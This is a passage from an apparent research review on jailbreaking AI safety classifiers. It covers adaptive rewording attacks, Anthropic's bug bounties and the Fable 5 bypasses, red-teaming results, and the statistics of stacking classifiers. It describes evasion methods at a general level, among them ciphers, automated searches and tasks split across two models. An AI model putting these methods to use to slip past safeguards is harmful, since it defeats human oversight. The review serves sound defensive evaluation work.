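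The attacker's ability made a much larger difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the success rate was 73.0% for texts reworded by DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% for those reworded by the smaller Qwen3-32B, and 12.3% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored so low mainly because it refused, issued warnings or turned the texts into acceptable ones. Gemini had missed 37.1% of the original texts, so an attacker using Qwen would have gained almost nothing by rewording them.

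### Which attacker should set the standard?

Nasr and colleagues want researchers to judge a defence by the strongest attacker they can find, one who knows its design and has plenty of computing power. This has long been the convention in computer security, so that a test measures the strength of the defence rather than the limitations of the attacker. They think defences for language models are repeating the history of image classifiers, where researchers repeatedly published defences that variants of known attacks then broke. Developers train on collections of known attacks and test on similar ones, while real attackers can try something else. A failed attack never proves that a defence is secure, and it is weak evidence unless the attacker tried hard.

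The case against this standard is that most people who misuse a chatbot can't access the classifier's parameters or scores, don't know how to automate a search and won't spend much time or money. A rate of 90% under ideal conditions could therefore be much higher than the rate an operator will see in practice. Nasr and colleagues partly accept this argument, saying that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks. Xin and colleagues similarly defend filters on the grounds that they force attackers to use more resources.

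Lack of access is the least convincing part of that case. Everyone has full access to open guard models, and the adaptive attack on OpenAI's filter needed only its verdicts. Attackers can also practise on one classifier before attacking another. When Jian and colleagues took texts reworded to get past one moderator and tried them on another, 49% to 55% got through without further changes. The same moderators had missed only 32% to 37% of the original texts.

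Skill matters more, as the results with different rewording models show. But attackers can use what more skilled people have made and shared, such as the templates that Bassani and Sanchez used against Llama Guard 3 8B.

The effort an attack takes varies enormously. The adaptive attack on OpenAI's filter took an average of two or three rounds per success, while the search against LADE went through 25,600 candidates per prompt. An operator that suspends accounts after repeated blocks could make a long search much harder, at least if the attacker can't run the same classifier privately.

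The right standard depends on how much harm a single success can do. A platform that wants less spam benefits from every post it blocks, so it needs to know how its classifier performs against typical spammers. A developer trying to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon has to worry about the most capable attacker, especially one whose method works on many questions. Nasr and colleagues are right that static tests can't support a claim of safety in the second case. But the developer also needs to know whether breaking a defence takes an afternoon or several months of expert work, and the rates they report don't measure that. Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to attack deployed classifiers, measure that effort more directly.

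## How have the classifiers on deployed models held up under long red-teaming?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The safety classifiers with the best-documented red-teaming are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions and published how many attempts they made and how many of their methods worked. Most of this record is Anthropic's account of its own product, although some findings are unflattering.

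### From written rules to training data

A classifier for chemical weapons has to learn from requests for help with chemical weapons, and real ones are hard to collect. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write them from the constitution, their list of permitted and forbidden content. The chemical weapons version lists acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production as harmful, and topics such as common medications and high-school chemistry as harmless. A model without refusal training wrote requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any refusals.

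The researchers then made more examples from these by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and had it invent new attacks, some spread over several messages. They added ordinary harmless requests from contractors as well.

The harmless half of the constitution is meant to keep the classifier from treating any mention of chemistry as a bad sign. It only partly succeeded, since false alarms rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic. The method's main attraction is speed, because the developer can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data without waiting for real cases. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection at a fixed false-alarm rate.

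### The first version

The first results date from January 2025 and concern versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has long since replaced. For an automated test, Sharma and colleagues combined published jailbreak techniques, ideas from in-house attackers, and transformations such as ciphers and translation to create prompts that sought answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web page on the classifiers puts the total at 10,000 prompts. The success rate was 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them.

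The researchers measured the 4.4% rate on 5,681 prompts whose techniques and transformations they had kept out of the training data. About 250 prompts succeeded, but no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. The rate may slightly understate how often jailbreaks succeed, because the researchers also chose the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many prompts as possible in their jailbreak dataset. They had only two thresholds to set, so the effect is probably small. A larger limitation is that they fixed the prompts in advance, so nobody revised failed attempts against the finished classifiers.

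People red-teamed an earlier prototype for two months in a separate bug bounty. Anthropic received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and invited 405 people. About 183 took an active part, which meant sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times. They knew how the system worked. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unrestricted model's answer. For most of the programme, participants could submit a method, learn which of its answers had passed, and try once more.

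Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours spent red-teaming by counting the blocks of time in which usage logs showed each participant was active, then calibrating the total against self-reported hours from a survey. Their estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's announcements corresponds to the low end of that interval, and even that may be too high if participants exaggerated their hours.

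None of the 113 reports contained detailed enough answers to all ten questions. There were four successful reports on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so a different set of ten could have produced a noticeably different result.

One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed completely because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the attacker still received the text, so anyone judging the safety of the whole product should count it. Cunningham and colleagues later listed infrastructure bugs among the things that can act as jailbreaks in practice.

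The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, across all their reports combined. Sharma and colleagues used this 60% rate in a rough model, which they call illustrative, of how much the classifiers would hinder someone carrying out a long technical process. If each step has a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer and the steps are independent, the chance of getting one for all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. For 20 steps it is about 0.004%. (The model also gives the attacker partial information on the remaining steps.) The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A universal jailbreak would work on nearly every step, and an attacker who fails on one step can try again.

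The bounty's other weakness is that the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and invited people to attack it. This model probably used the improved, more usable version of the classifiers, since both concerned chemical weapons. Attackers had to get the model to answer eight questions in order.

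Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another used a method that was a borderline case, because the participant had to supply parts of the final answer. The other two used methods that Anthropic did not consider universal.

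Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated users who repeatedly set them off and retrained the classifiers on what it found. But the demonstration lasted only a week and all four successes came at the end of it, so a longer one would probably have produced more.

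Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attributes the universal jailbreak to a "bug bounty program". The bounty described in the 2025 paper produced no universal jailbreak, so the phrase presumably refers to the public demonstration, which also offered prizes.

### Twenty-one serious vulnerabilities

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four systems, all guarding against the same kinds of weapons. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions, with each answer earning at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model's answer. The most a participant could earn ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

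| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade (a small exchange classifier, then a larger one) | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
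| Production system (a probe, then a probe and classifier combined) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rate falls by almost three quarters from the first row to the last. But the last row is based on a single vulnerability, and by chance that count could easily have been zero or three.

The intervals allow for this kind of luck. They treat each count as a Poisson variable, which is appropriate for rare events that occur independently at a constant rate. If the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k events is

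e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

For a count of one, the lower limit is 0.025, the value of λ at which one or more events would have a 2.5% chance. The upper limit is 5.57, the value at which one or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both by 198 (thousand queries) gives a range from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. The same calculation for 13 events gives limits of 6.92 and 22.23, or 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand. The two intervals overlap between 0.010 and 0.028.

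Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is useful. The production system received 22% of the two systems' combined queries. If both systems were equally easy to break, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the production system, and the chance of one or none turning up there would have been about 15%. The improvement may be real, but these counts are weak evidence for it.

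The evidence for the exchange design is somewhat stronger when the three newer systems, which all judge the answer along with the request, are pooled. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If the change had made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the newer systems would have occurred between 4% and 5% of the time. The exchange classifier's 2 vulnerabilities are much weaker evidence on their own, because a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in four. Anthropic nevertheless says in its summary that the design cut successful jailbreaks by more than half.

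Even these calculations probably understate the uncertainty. One skilled participant can find several related methods, so the discoveries are not fully independent. The rules of the bounty also changed before the tests of the two-stage and production systems. Participants received sample questions with grading rubrics, which Cunningham and colleagues found made them more efficient, and could earn more for methods that worked on every question. Both changes should have raised the number of serious vulnerabilities found per query. But queries no longer counted against a fixed allowance of credits, so participants had less reason to use them sparingly. That would lower the rate even if the classifiers were no better. Half the target questions were also new, and the earlier bounty had shown how much the choice of question matters.

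The query totals exclude users whom the classifiers blocked no more than 5% of the time, because such users may not have been attacking. The filter is sensible, but it would also exclude an attacker whose method rarely triggered a block.

A few of the vulnerabilities were universal, meaning that they got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The last-generation system had four of these, which took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the people who found them. The exchange classifier had one, which took 100 hours. Bounty participants found none in the other two systems. The production system's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find, in a campaign that lasted an estimated 1,736 hours in total.

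According to a footnote, expert attackers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty had produced none in 569,000 queries, probably because its participants were less skilled, less well equipped or less persistent than these experts. The bounty's figures could not have revealed that difference. The production system's results may also reflect the limits of its attackers, and it received about a third as many queries.

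The later systems improved more clearly in how much computing they use. The improved classifiers of 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, while Anthropic says the production system adds about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

### An automated attack on the deployed classifiers

By May 2026, Anthropic's own researchers had reported a much worse result. Zhu and colleagues also measured how often their 28 jailbreaks, which mostly left strong models' answers intact, got past the latest deployed classifier. They tested three protected models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, with 25 harmful biology prompts that broke the classifier's written rules. For each jailbreak they calculated an evasion rate, the share of exchanges the classifier did not block.

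The strongest attack had an evasion rate of 92% to 100%, depending on the model. One hand-written prompt injection reached 84% on two of the three models. Some complex ciphers reached 52% to 92%, but they lowered the quality of the answers much more. Most of the other jailbreaks had evasion rates near zero.

These figures are approximate because each is based on only 25 prompts. A rate of 92% is 23 prompts out of 25, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 99%. If none of the 25 got through, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. Many of the jailbreaks with rates near zero had come from Anthropic's bug bounty, so the company had already had a chance to train its classifiers against them.

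An exchange can also get past the classifier because the model refused or gave a useless reply. This probably explains little of the strongest attack's success, since that attack reduced the models' accuracy on harmless questions by less than 5%.

Davies and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed about 660,000 queries, many of them flagged, to develop this attack automatically against Anthropic's classifiers. The whole bounty on the production system used 198,000 queries, less than a third as many. The bounty's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore compatible with the institute's success in a longer search.

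The usual reply is that a real attacker could not get that far, because an operator that reviews accounts, instead of judging each message separately, would notice one that kept setting off the classifiers. The production system flagged 0.05% of ordinary queries, so someone who sent 10,000 of them could expect about five flags. An automated search would produce far more, and Anthropic could suspend the account long before the search finished. Bounty participants don't face this risk, because the company has asked them to trigger the classifiers repeatedly.

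Account bans should work well against attackers who search from a single account, and probably against most amateurs. They are weaker against an organisation that can spread its queries over many accounts, or anyone who obtains a finished attack from someone else. Zhu and colleagues ran the search once and obtained 135 reusable pieces of text. They picked one at random for each question and evaded the classifier at least 92% of the time. Someone using those texts would trigger few flags. Because bans mainly protect against the search, the operator also has to find out about a successful attack and retrain the classifier before the attack spreads. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Cunningham and colleagues measured how often monitoring would catch an attacker in time.

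### Fable 5 and the argument over what counts as a jailbreak

Anthropic has since applied the same design to cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests are harder to tell apart. Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had evaluated on cybersecurity tasks, so the public release of Fable depended heavily on its classifiers. When the classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

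Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private companies and Anthropic's own staff attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them had found a universal jailbreak by June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said that someone would probably find one eventually. It also planned to rely on monitoring, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate attacks.

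SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that one hacker said he had broken the model with a prompt shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Separately, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1.

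In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the safeguards were bypassed but disputes that this mattered. When it repeated the work with less capable models, many could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it considers the Amazon result a breach of that margin only.

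This is a good argument about the harm done by that particular bypass, but a weaker one about the classifiers' reliability, because a method that gets one borderline request through might also work on a more harmful one. Anthropic says that this method did not, and that no reported jailbreak had elicited the core behaviours it wanted to block.

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the Amazon technique, and it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Lee and colleagues found, however, that performance against an attack targeted in training can be a poor guide to performance against the next one. The new classifier also raised more false alarms on everyday coding and debugging, and The Decoder noted that users had already found the first release too restrictive. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old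 and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment comes secondhand from the company and doesn't include a rate of successful attacks.

By September, Anthropic had changed what the classifiers were supposed to block. Fable 5.1 allows anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, because Anthropic judged that this helps defenders more than attackers. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers have more to gain. Much of what the Amazon researchers obtained by a bypass in June would therefore be permitted three months later. A bypass rate in cybersecurity can fall because the operator permits more requests, even if the classifier is no better at recognising attacks.

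### What outside testers found in Fable 5.1

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which again consist of a probe followed by a separate classifier. The classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's static test. Three outside organisations then attacked them.

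| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, automated attack on code | 24 scenarios | Some vulnerabilities identified, as the rules allow, but no working exploits |
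| Gray Swan, automated attack in conversation | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |

(Dual-use questions are ones that both attackers and defenders have reason to ask.)

Gray Swan's conversation test is the closest of these to an attack success rate. The rate was 1% overall and zero on the 100 harmful questions, though a true rate of up to about 4% on those questions would also be consistent with that result.

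We can learn less from the absence of a universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs sent about 13,200 requests between them. If testers found serious vulnerabilities at the same rate as in Anthropic's last-generation classifiers, the weakest of the four systems in the January study, that many requests would yield an average of 0.25, with a 78% chance of finding none. The comparison is rough, because the January study concerned weapons of mass destruction and its participants may have been less productive than professional testers, but a test of this size could not distinguish a very strong classifier from a moderately strong one.

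Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that one was permitted work on fixing a vulnerability. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never told Fable 5.1 what the requests were for. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

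Anthropic doesn't regard these as failures of the classifier, since each request was acceptable under its rules and the classifier blocked requests that stated the goal openly. It also expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. But the sessions pose the same problem as requests spread over a conversation, and this version is harder to fix. Even a classifier that checked everything sent to Fable 5.1 would not have detected the target or the overall goal, because the second model assembled the exploit in three of the four successful sessions and, in the fourth, wrote the component that aimed the attack at its target.

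In its internal tests, Anthropic uses a language model without refusal training as an automated attacker. The attacker is told when a request has been blocked, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. It gets 400 calls per attempt, and an automatic check determines whether it achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test. The test is adaptive, but 400 calls is far fewer than the 660,000 queries used in the UK institute's attack.

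An outside study used far more attempts, but its results reflect the models' refusal training as well as any classifiers, because it covered many kinds of harm. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attacks and 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. Both models withstood most of the attacks, but the researchers concluded that the remaining weakness was larger than the overall totals suggested. A later version added Fable 5.1 and counted an attack as successful only if four of five language models agreed, up from two of three in the first version.

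Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1, but a universal jailbreak could exist and still fall short of critical. The company's draft scale, published after it restored access to Fable 5, adds up scores for four things: how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. Even a universal jailbreak scores zero on the last of these if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted tester kept it confidential. The scale also measures the benefit to the attacker against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak is rated less severe as other models catch up.

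## Do several classifiers together let through less than one?

Two classifiers that each miss 20% of harmful prompts will together miss 4% (20% of 20%) only if the second catches the prompts that got past the first as often as it catches any others. The pair will probably miss more than that, because prompts that get past one classifier are often hard to detect, so the other is more likely than usual to miss them too.

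When two classifiers check the same text and either can block it, the share of harmful texts that gets past both is exactly

p1 p2 + r √(p1(1 − p1) p2(1 − p2))

where p1 and p2 are the separate miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. The product p1 p2 is the result for independent classifiers, and the rest of the formula adds the misses that coincide more often than chance would produce. If both classifiers miss 20% and r is 0.6, the addition is 0.6 × 0.16, or 9.6%, and the pair misses 13.6%. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same texts and the new classifier contributes nothing.

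At 13.6%, the new classifier still catches about a third of what the old one missed. Whether it is worth adding depends on false alarms. Two classifiers that each flag 1% of harmless texts will together flag between 1% and 2%. The operator could reach the same false-alarm rate with the original classifier alone by lowering its threshold, so a fair test compares the pair with a single classifier at that rate.

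### Seven safeguards in a row

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people who recommend stacking safeguards usually assume, without measuring, that the safeguards fail on different inputs. They tested seven safeguards on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. Only three are trained classifiers: a guard model with eight billion parameters, a probe that reads a middle layer of the main model, and a probe that reads an early layer. The other four are a filter for improbable text, an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse, the statistic that flags odd strings of tokens, and a method that answers several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority.

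The main attack was a genetic search that combined stock sentences into an introduction for each of 100 harmful requests. It adapted to whichever safeguard it faced. Alotaibi and Ahmed used the results to answer three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Do the same requests get past both safeguards if the attacker can write a different prompt for each?
- Does the same prompt get past both?
- How often does an attacker get past the whole stack?

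The same requests did tend to get past different safeguards. On Vicuna, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.65 for every pair of safeguards that didn't include the guard model. This doesn't show that the safeguards share a weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others even without safeguards. Two separate runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. Allowing for differences in how easy the requests were removed 71% of the average correlation, and no pair stood out clearly from what the attack produced without any safeguards.

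The formula describes two checks on the same text, so it applies to the question about prompts. To answer it, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts through every safeguard. The early-layer probe and the filter for improbable text had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. The middle-layer probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786. A high correlation can therefore mean that two classifiers miss the same kinds of attack or that neither blocks anything at its current threshold.

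To test classifiers together, the researchers attacked several combinations directly. They compared the share of requests that got through each combination with a predicted share, which was the share that had got past every one of its classifiers when each was attacked separately.

| Safeguards on Vicuna | Attack success, strongest member alone | Predicted for the combination | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
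| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| The two probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model made no measurable difference. The two probes together did no better than the middle-layer probe alone, and the same was true of the three other pairs tested. Without the guard model, six safeguards together beat the best of the six by 7 or 8 percentage points, less than half the predicted improvement.

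Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards, but for the pairs, luck in the attack may be enough to explain it. With no safeguards, the search succeeded on 74% of requests, and the results of separate runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula, two such runs would both succeed on about 67% of requests, the same as the prediction for the two probes. This method would therefore predict a 7-point improvement from a pair of safeguards that had no effect.

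Multiplying attack success rates is even worse. If six safeguards were useless, attacks would succeed 74% of the time against each one and against all six together. Multiplying the rates would give 0.74^6, or about 16%, because it counts the main model's own refusals six times. The formula is safe to use with classifiers' miss rates on a fixed set of texts, but not with success rates from separate attacks on a guarded model.

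### A different attack on the guard model

The guard model provided nearly all of the stack's protection, reducing the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attack in which a language model reads each reply and rewrites its prompt. This attack tested about 24 candidates per request, a thirtieth as many as the genetic search, yet it got past the guard model and obtained a harmful answer 19% of the time.

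The rewriting attack succeeded only 22% of the time on unguarded Vicuna because of its small budget, and the guard model lowered that by about 3 points. The guard model likely had so little effect because the language model reworded the harmful request itself, while the genetic search left the request intact and added sentences around it. An attacker who tried both methods would have succeeded in 64 of 300 attempts, or 21%.

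The 2% for the full stack comes from the genetic search, so it is weak evidence of how the stack would do against the rewriting attack. With a small budget, the rewriting attack succeeded about as often against most of the other safeguards as it did with no safeguard. The added instruction was an exception, cutting the attack's success rate to 7%, although it had done nothing against the genetic search. This is the study's best argument for combining safeguards, because a defence that is useless against one kind of attack may be the strongest against another.

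The stack refused many harmless prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Vicuna refused 8 without any safeguards. The prompts resembled harmful ones, so the refusal rate on everyday traffic would be lower.

Combining classifiers that only block text can't produce unexpected refusals like these. If each gives the same verdict as it does alone, the combination blocks exactly the texts that at least one of them blocks. But two of the seven safeguards change what the main model reads or how it produces its answer, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to those two. The rise from 60% to 83% therefore shows a risk of mixing classifiers with other defences, but it is a poor estimate of how many refusals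 a second classifier would add.

Both guarded models are small and date from 2023, and Vicuna refuses much less readily than current commercial models. On Llama-2, which refuses more, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts, but the guard model alone had let through only about 1%. The stack also refused every harmless prompt in the test. Without safeguards, Llama-2 had already refused half of them, so there was little room to measure what the stack added.

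### A probe with a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues gained much more from combining classifiers. They paired a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with an external classifier, a separate model they had made from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested the pair on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Neither classifier had been trained on any exchanges from these people.

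The probe and the external classifier together had a substantially lower attack success rate than either alone. They also did better than two external classifiers together, which take more compute to run. The two external classifiers largely matched in which exchanges they ranked as most suspicious, while the probe's ranking differed more from theirs. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe picks up signals that complement those in the text, even though it was trained on the same kind of data.

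It also matters that they averaged the two classifiers' scores and applied one threshold, rather than blocking a text when either classifier flagged it. They tested every classifier and combination at their usual 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, so no combination could do better by raising more false alarms.

Averaging the scores of two classifiers can help. Suppose that each misses 20% of harmful texts when it flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and that their scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the system blocks whatever either one flags, both thresholds have to rise to keep the total false-alarm rate at 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the pair then misses about 7% of harmful texts, rather than the 4% it would miss at the original thresholds. Averaging the scores instead brings the miss rate below 1%, because the system can block a text that gets fairly high scores from both classifiers,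 and a harmless text that gets an unusually high score from one usually gets a normal score from the other. If the errors in the scores have a correlation of 0.6, the averaged system misses about 10%.

Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average on the same exchanges they used for the test, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are, but equal weights did almost as well. More seriously, the test used existing exchanges, so nobody had revised an attack to get past the pair. Anthropic's production system uses a similar combination, but its red-teaming record is too limited to show how much the pairing contributed.

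Google DeepMind obtained a similar result for cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain cases, about 8%, to the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone, and cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.

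The error bars are wide and overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain. The researchers also weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a lower error score need not mean fewer successful attacks. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

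### Do the findings conflict?

Averaging doesn't explain the whole difference between Anthropic's result and the disappointing results from combining classifiers on Vicuna. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested both averaging and blocking when either classifier raised a flag, and neither helped much.

Karne took 647 harmful requests and had a language model write blunt, direct and indirect versions of each, with the same intent. Google's Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. A request counted as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight tries. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version but answered the direct or indirect one. Karne measured how many of these got past four guard models and three classifiers that read Gemma's activations, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

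| Classifiers | False-alarm rate | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, the best single classifier | 1% | 153 |
| Best pair, averaging the scores | 1% | 133 |
| All seven together | 1% | 184 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard with a lower threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| Best pair, blocking if either flags | 1.8% | 108 |

The best pair reduced misses from 153 to 108, but most of that drop came from its higher false-alarm rate. Lowering gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold to match that rate reduced misses to 116 without a second classifier. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, none of the 21 pairs beat the best single classifier when either flag was enough to block, and averaging helped only one pair. Using all seven classifiers gave worse results, presumably because each had to be less sensitive to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 1%.

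In 15 of the 21 pairs, both classifiers missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. According to Karne, this is because guard models and the main model both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Softer wording weakens the signal of harm in Gemma's activations, so a probe that reads them misses the request for much the same reason that Gemma answers it.

That suggests a way to reconcile the studies. Many of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers hide the request in a cipher or code. The main model has to decode the request to answer it, so a probe may detect evidence of harm in its activations that a separate classifier can't detect in the text. A politely worded request needs no decoding, so the probe doesn't have this advantage. Neither Karne nor Cunningham and colleagues tested this explanation directly, but it fits both results.

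The classifiers also differed in quality. Anthropic's probe was nearly as good as the external classifier it was combined with, but the activation-based classifiers in Karne's test each missed at least 259 of the 344 requests, far more than gpt-oss-safeguard. On Vicuna, neither probe blocked any of the prompts that the genetic search had tailored to it. Adding a poor classifier to a good one helps little at a fixed false-alarm rate, even if their errors are fairly independent.

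The findings don't contradict each other, because Alotaibi and Ahmed tested weak probes against an adaptive attacker, while Cunningham and colleagues tested a strong probe against old attacks. Neither study shows whether Anthropic's advantage would last against an adaptive attacker. To find out, researchers would need to give such an attacker the same budget against the pair and against each classifier alone.

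For softly worded requests, at least, better training helped more than adding classifiers. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. On a separate set of 88 requests that Gemma would answer only in a softer wording, the share the guard missed fell from 78% to 6%. But the share of harmless prompts it flagged for containing a violent word, such as a question about killing a computer process, rose from 0.4% to 9%.

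### Checking the prompt and then the answer

Checking the answer as well as the prompt is another way to make misses less alike, because the two checks read different text. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a defence with an input layer and an output layer. The input layer puts markers around the user's message, tells the model to treat everything inside them as data, and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. Only the output layer acts as a classifier. In that layer, the main model rereads its own answer, without the conversation that led to it, and judges whether the answer is harmful.

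The researchers ran each of 300 harmful requests from a fixed benchmark once. They then gave a language model up to ten attempts at each request, and it revised its prompt after every failure.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 74% | 22% | 48% |
| Reminder only | 23% | 60% | 8% | 16% |
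| Markers only | 20% | 57% | 7% | 31% |
| Markers, reminder and output check | 10% | 45% | 4% | 12% |

The full defence had the lowest attack success rate in every column, though its small lead over the reminder alone on Llama could be due to chance. On Qwen, ten attempts raised its failure rate from 10% to 45%. The output check accounted for much of the benefit against fixed prompts. Without it, the rate on Qwen would have been 18%, only 2 points lower than with the markers alone.

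The output check also caused fewer false refusals than the other layer. The full defence refused 20% of a set of difficult harmless prompts on Qwen and 26% on Llama, compared with 10% and 8% without it. The output check caused 20 of the full defence's 113 false refusals across the two models.

On Qwen, 73% of the requests that got past the markers also got past the reminder. Bayoumi and colleagues argue from this that the two input defences fail on largely the same requests, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so the overlap would have been 60% even if the defences were independent. By the formula, an overlap of 73% means a correlation of only about 0.3, and some of that must come from requests that easily get past any defence.

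Even a pipeline that blocks every existing attack it is tested on can fail against an attack designed for it. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) reported in *STACK* that such an attack succeeded 71% of the time against input and output classifiers, compared with 0% for an earlier attack.

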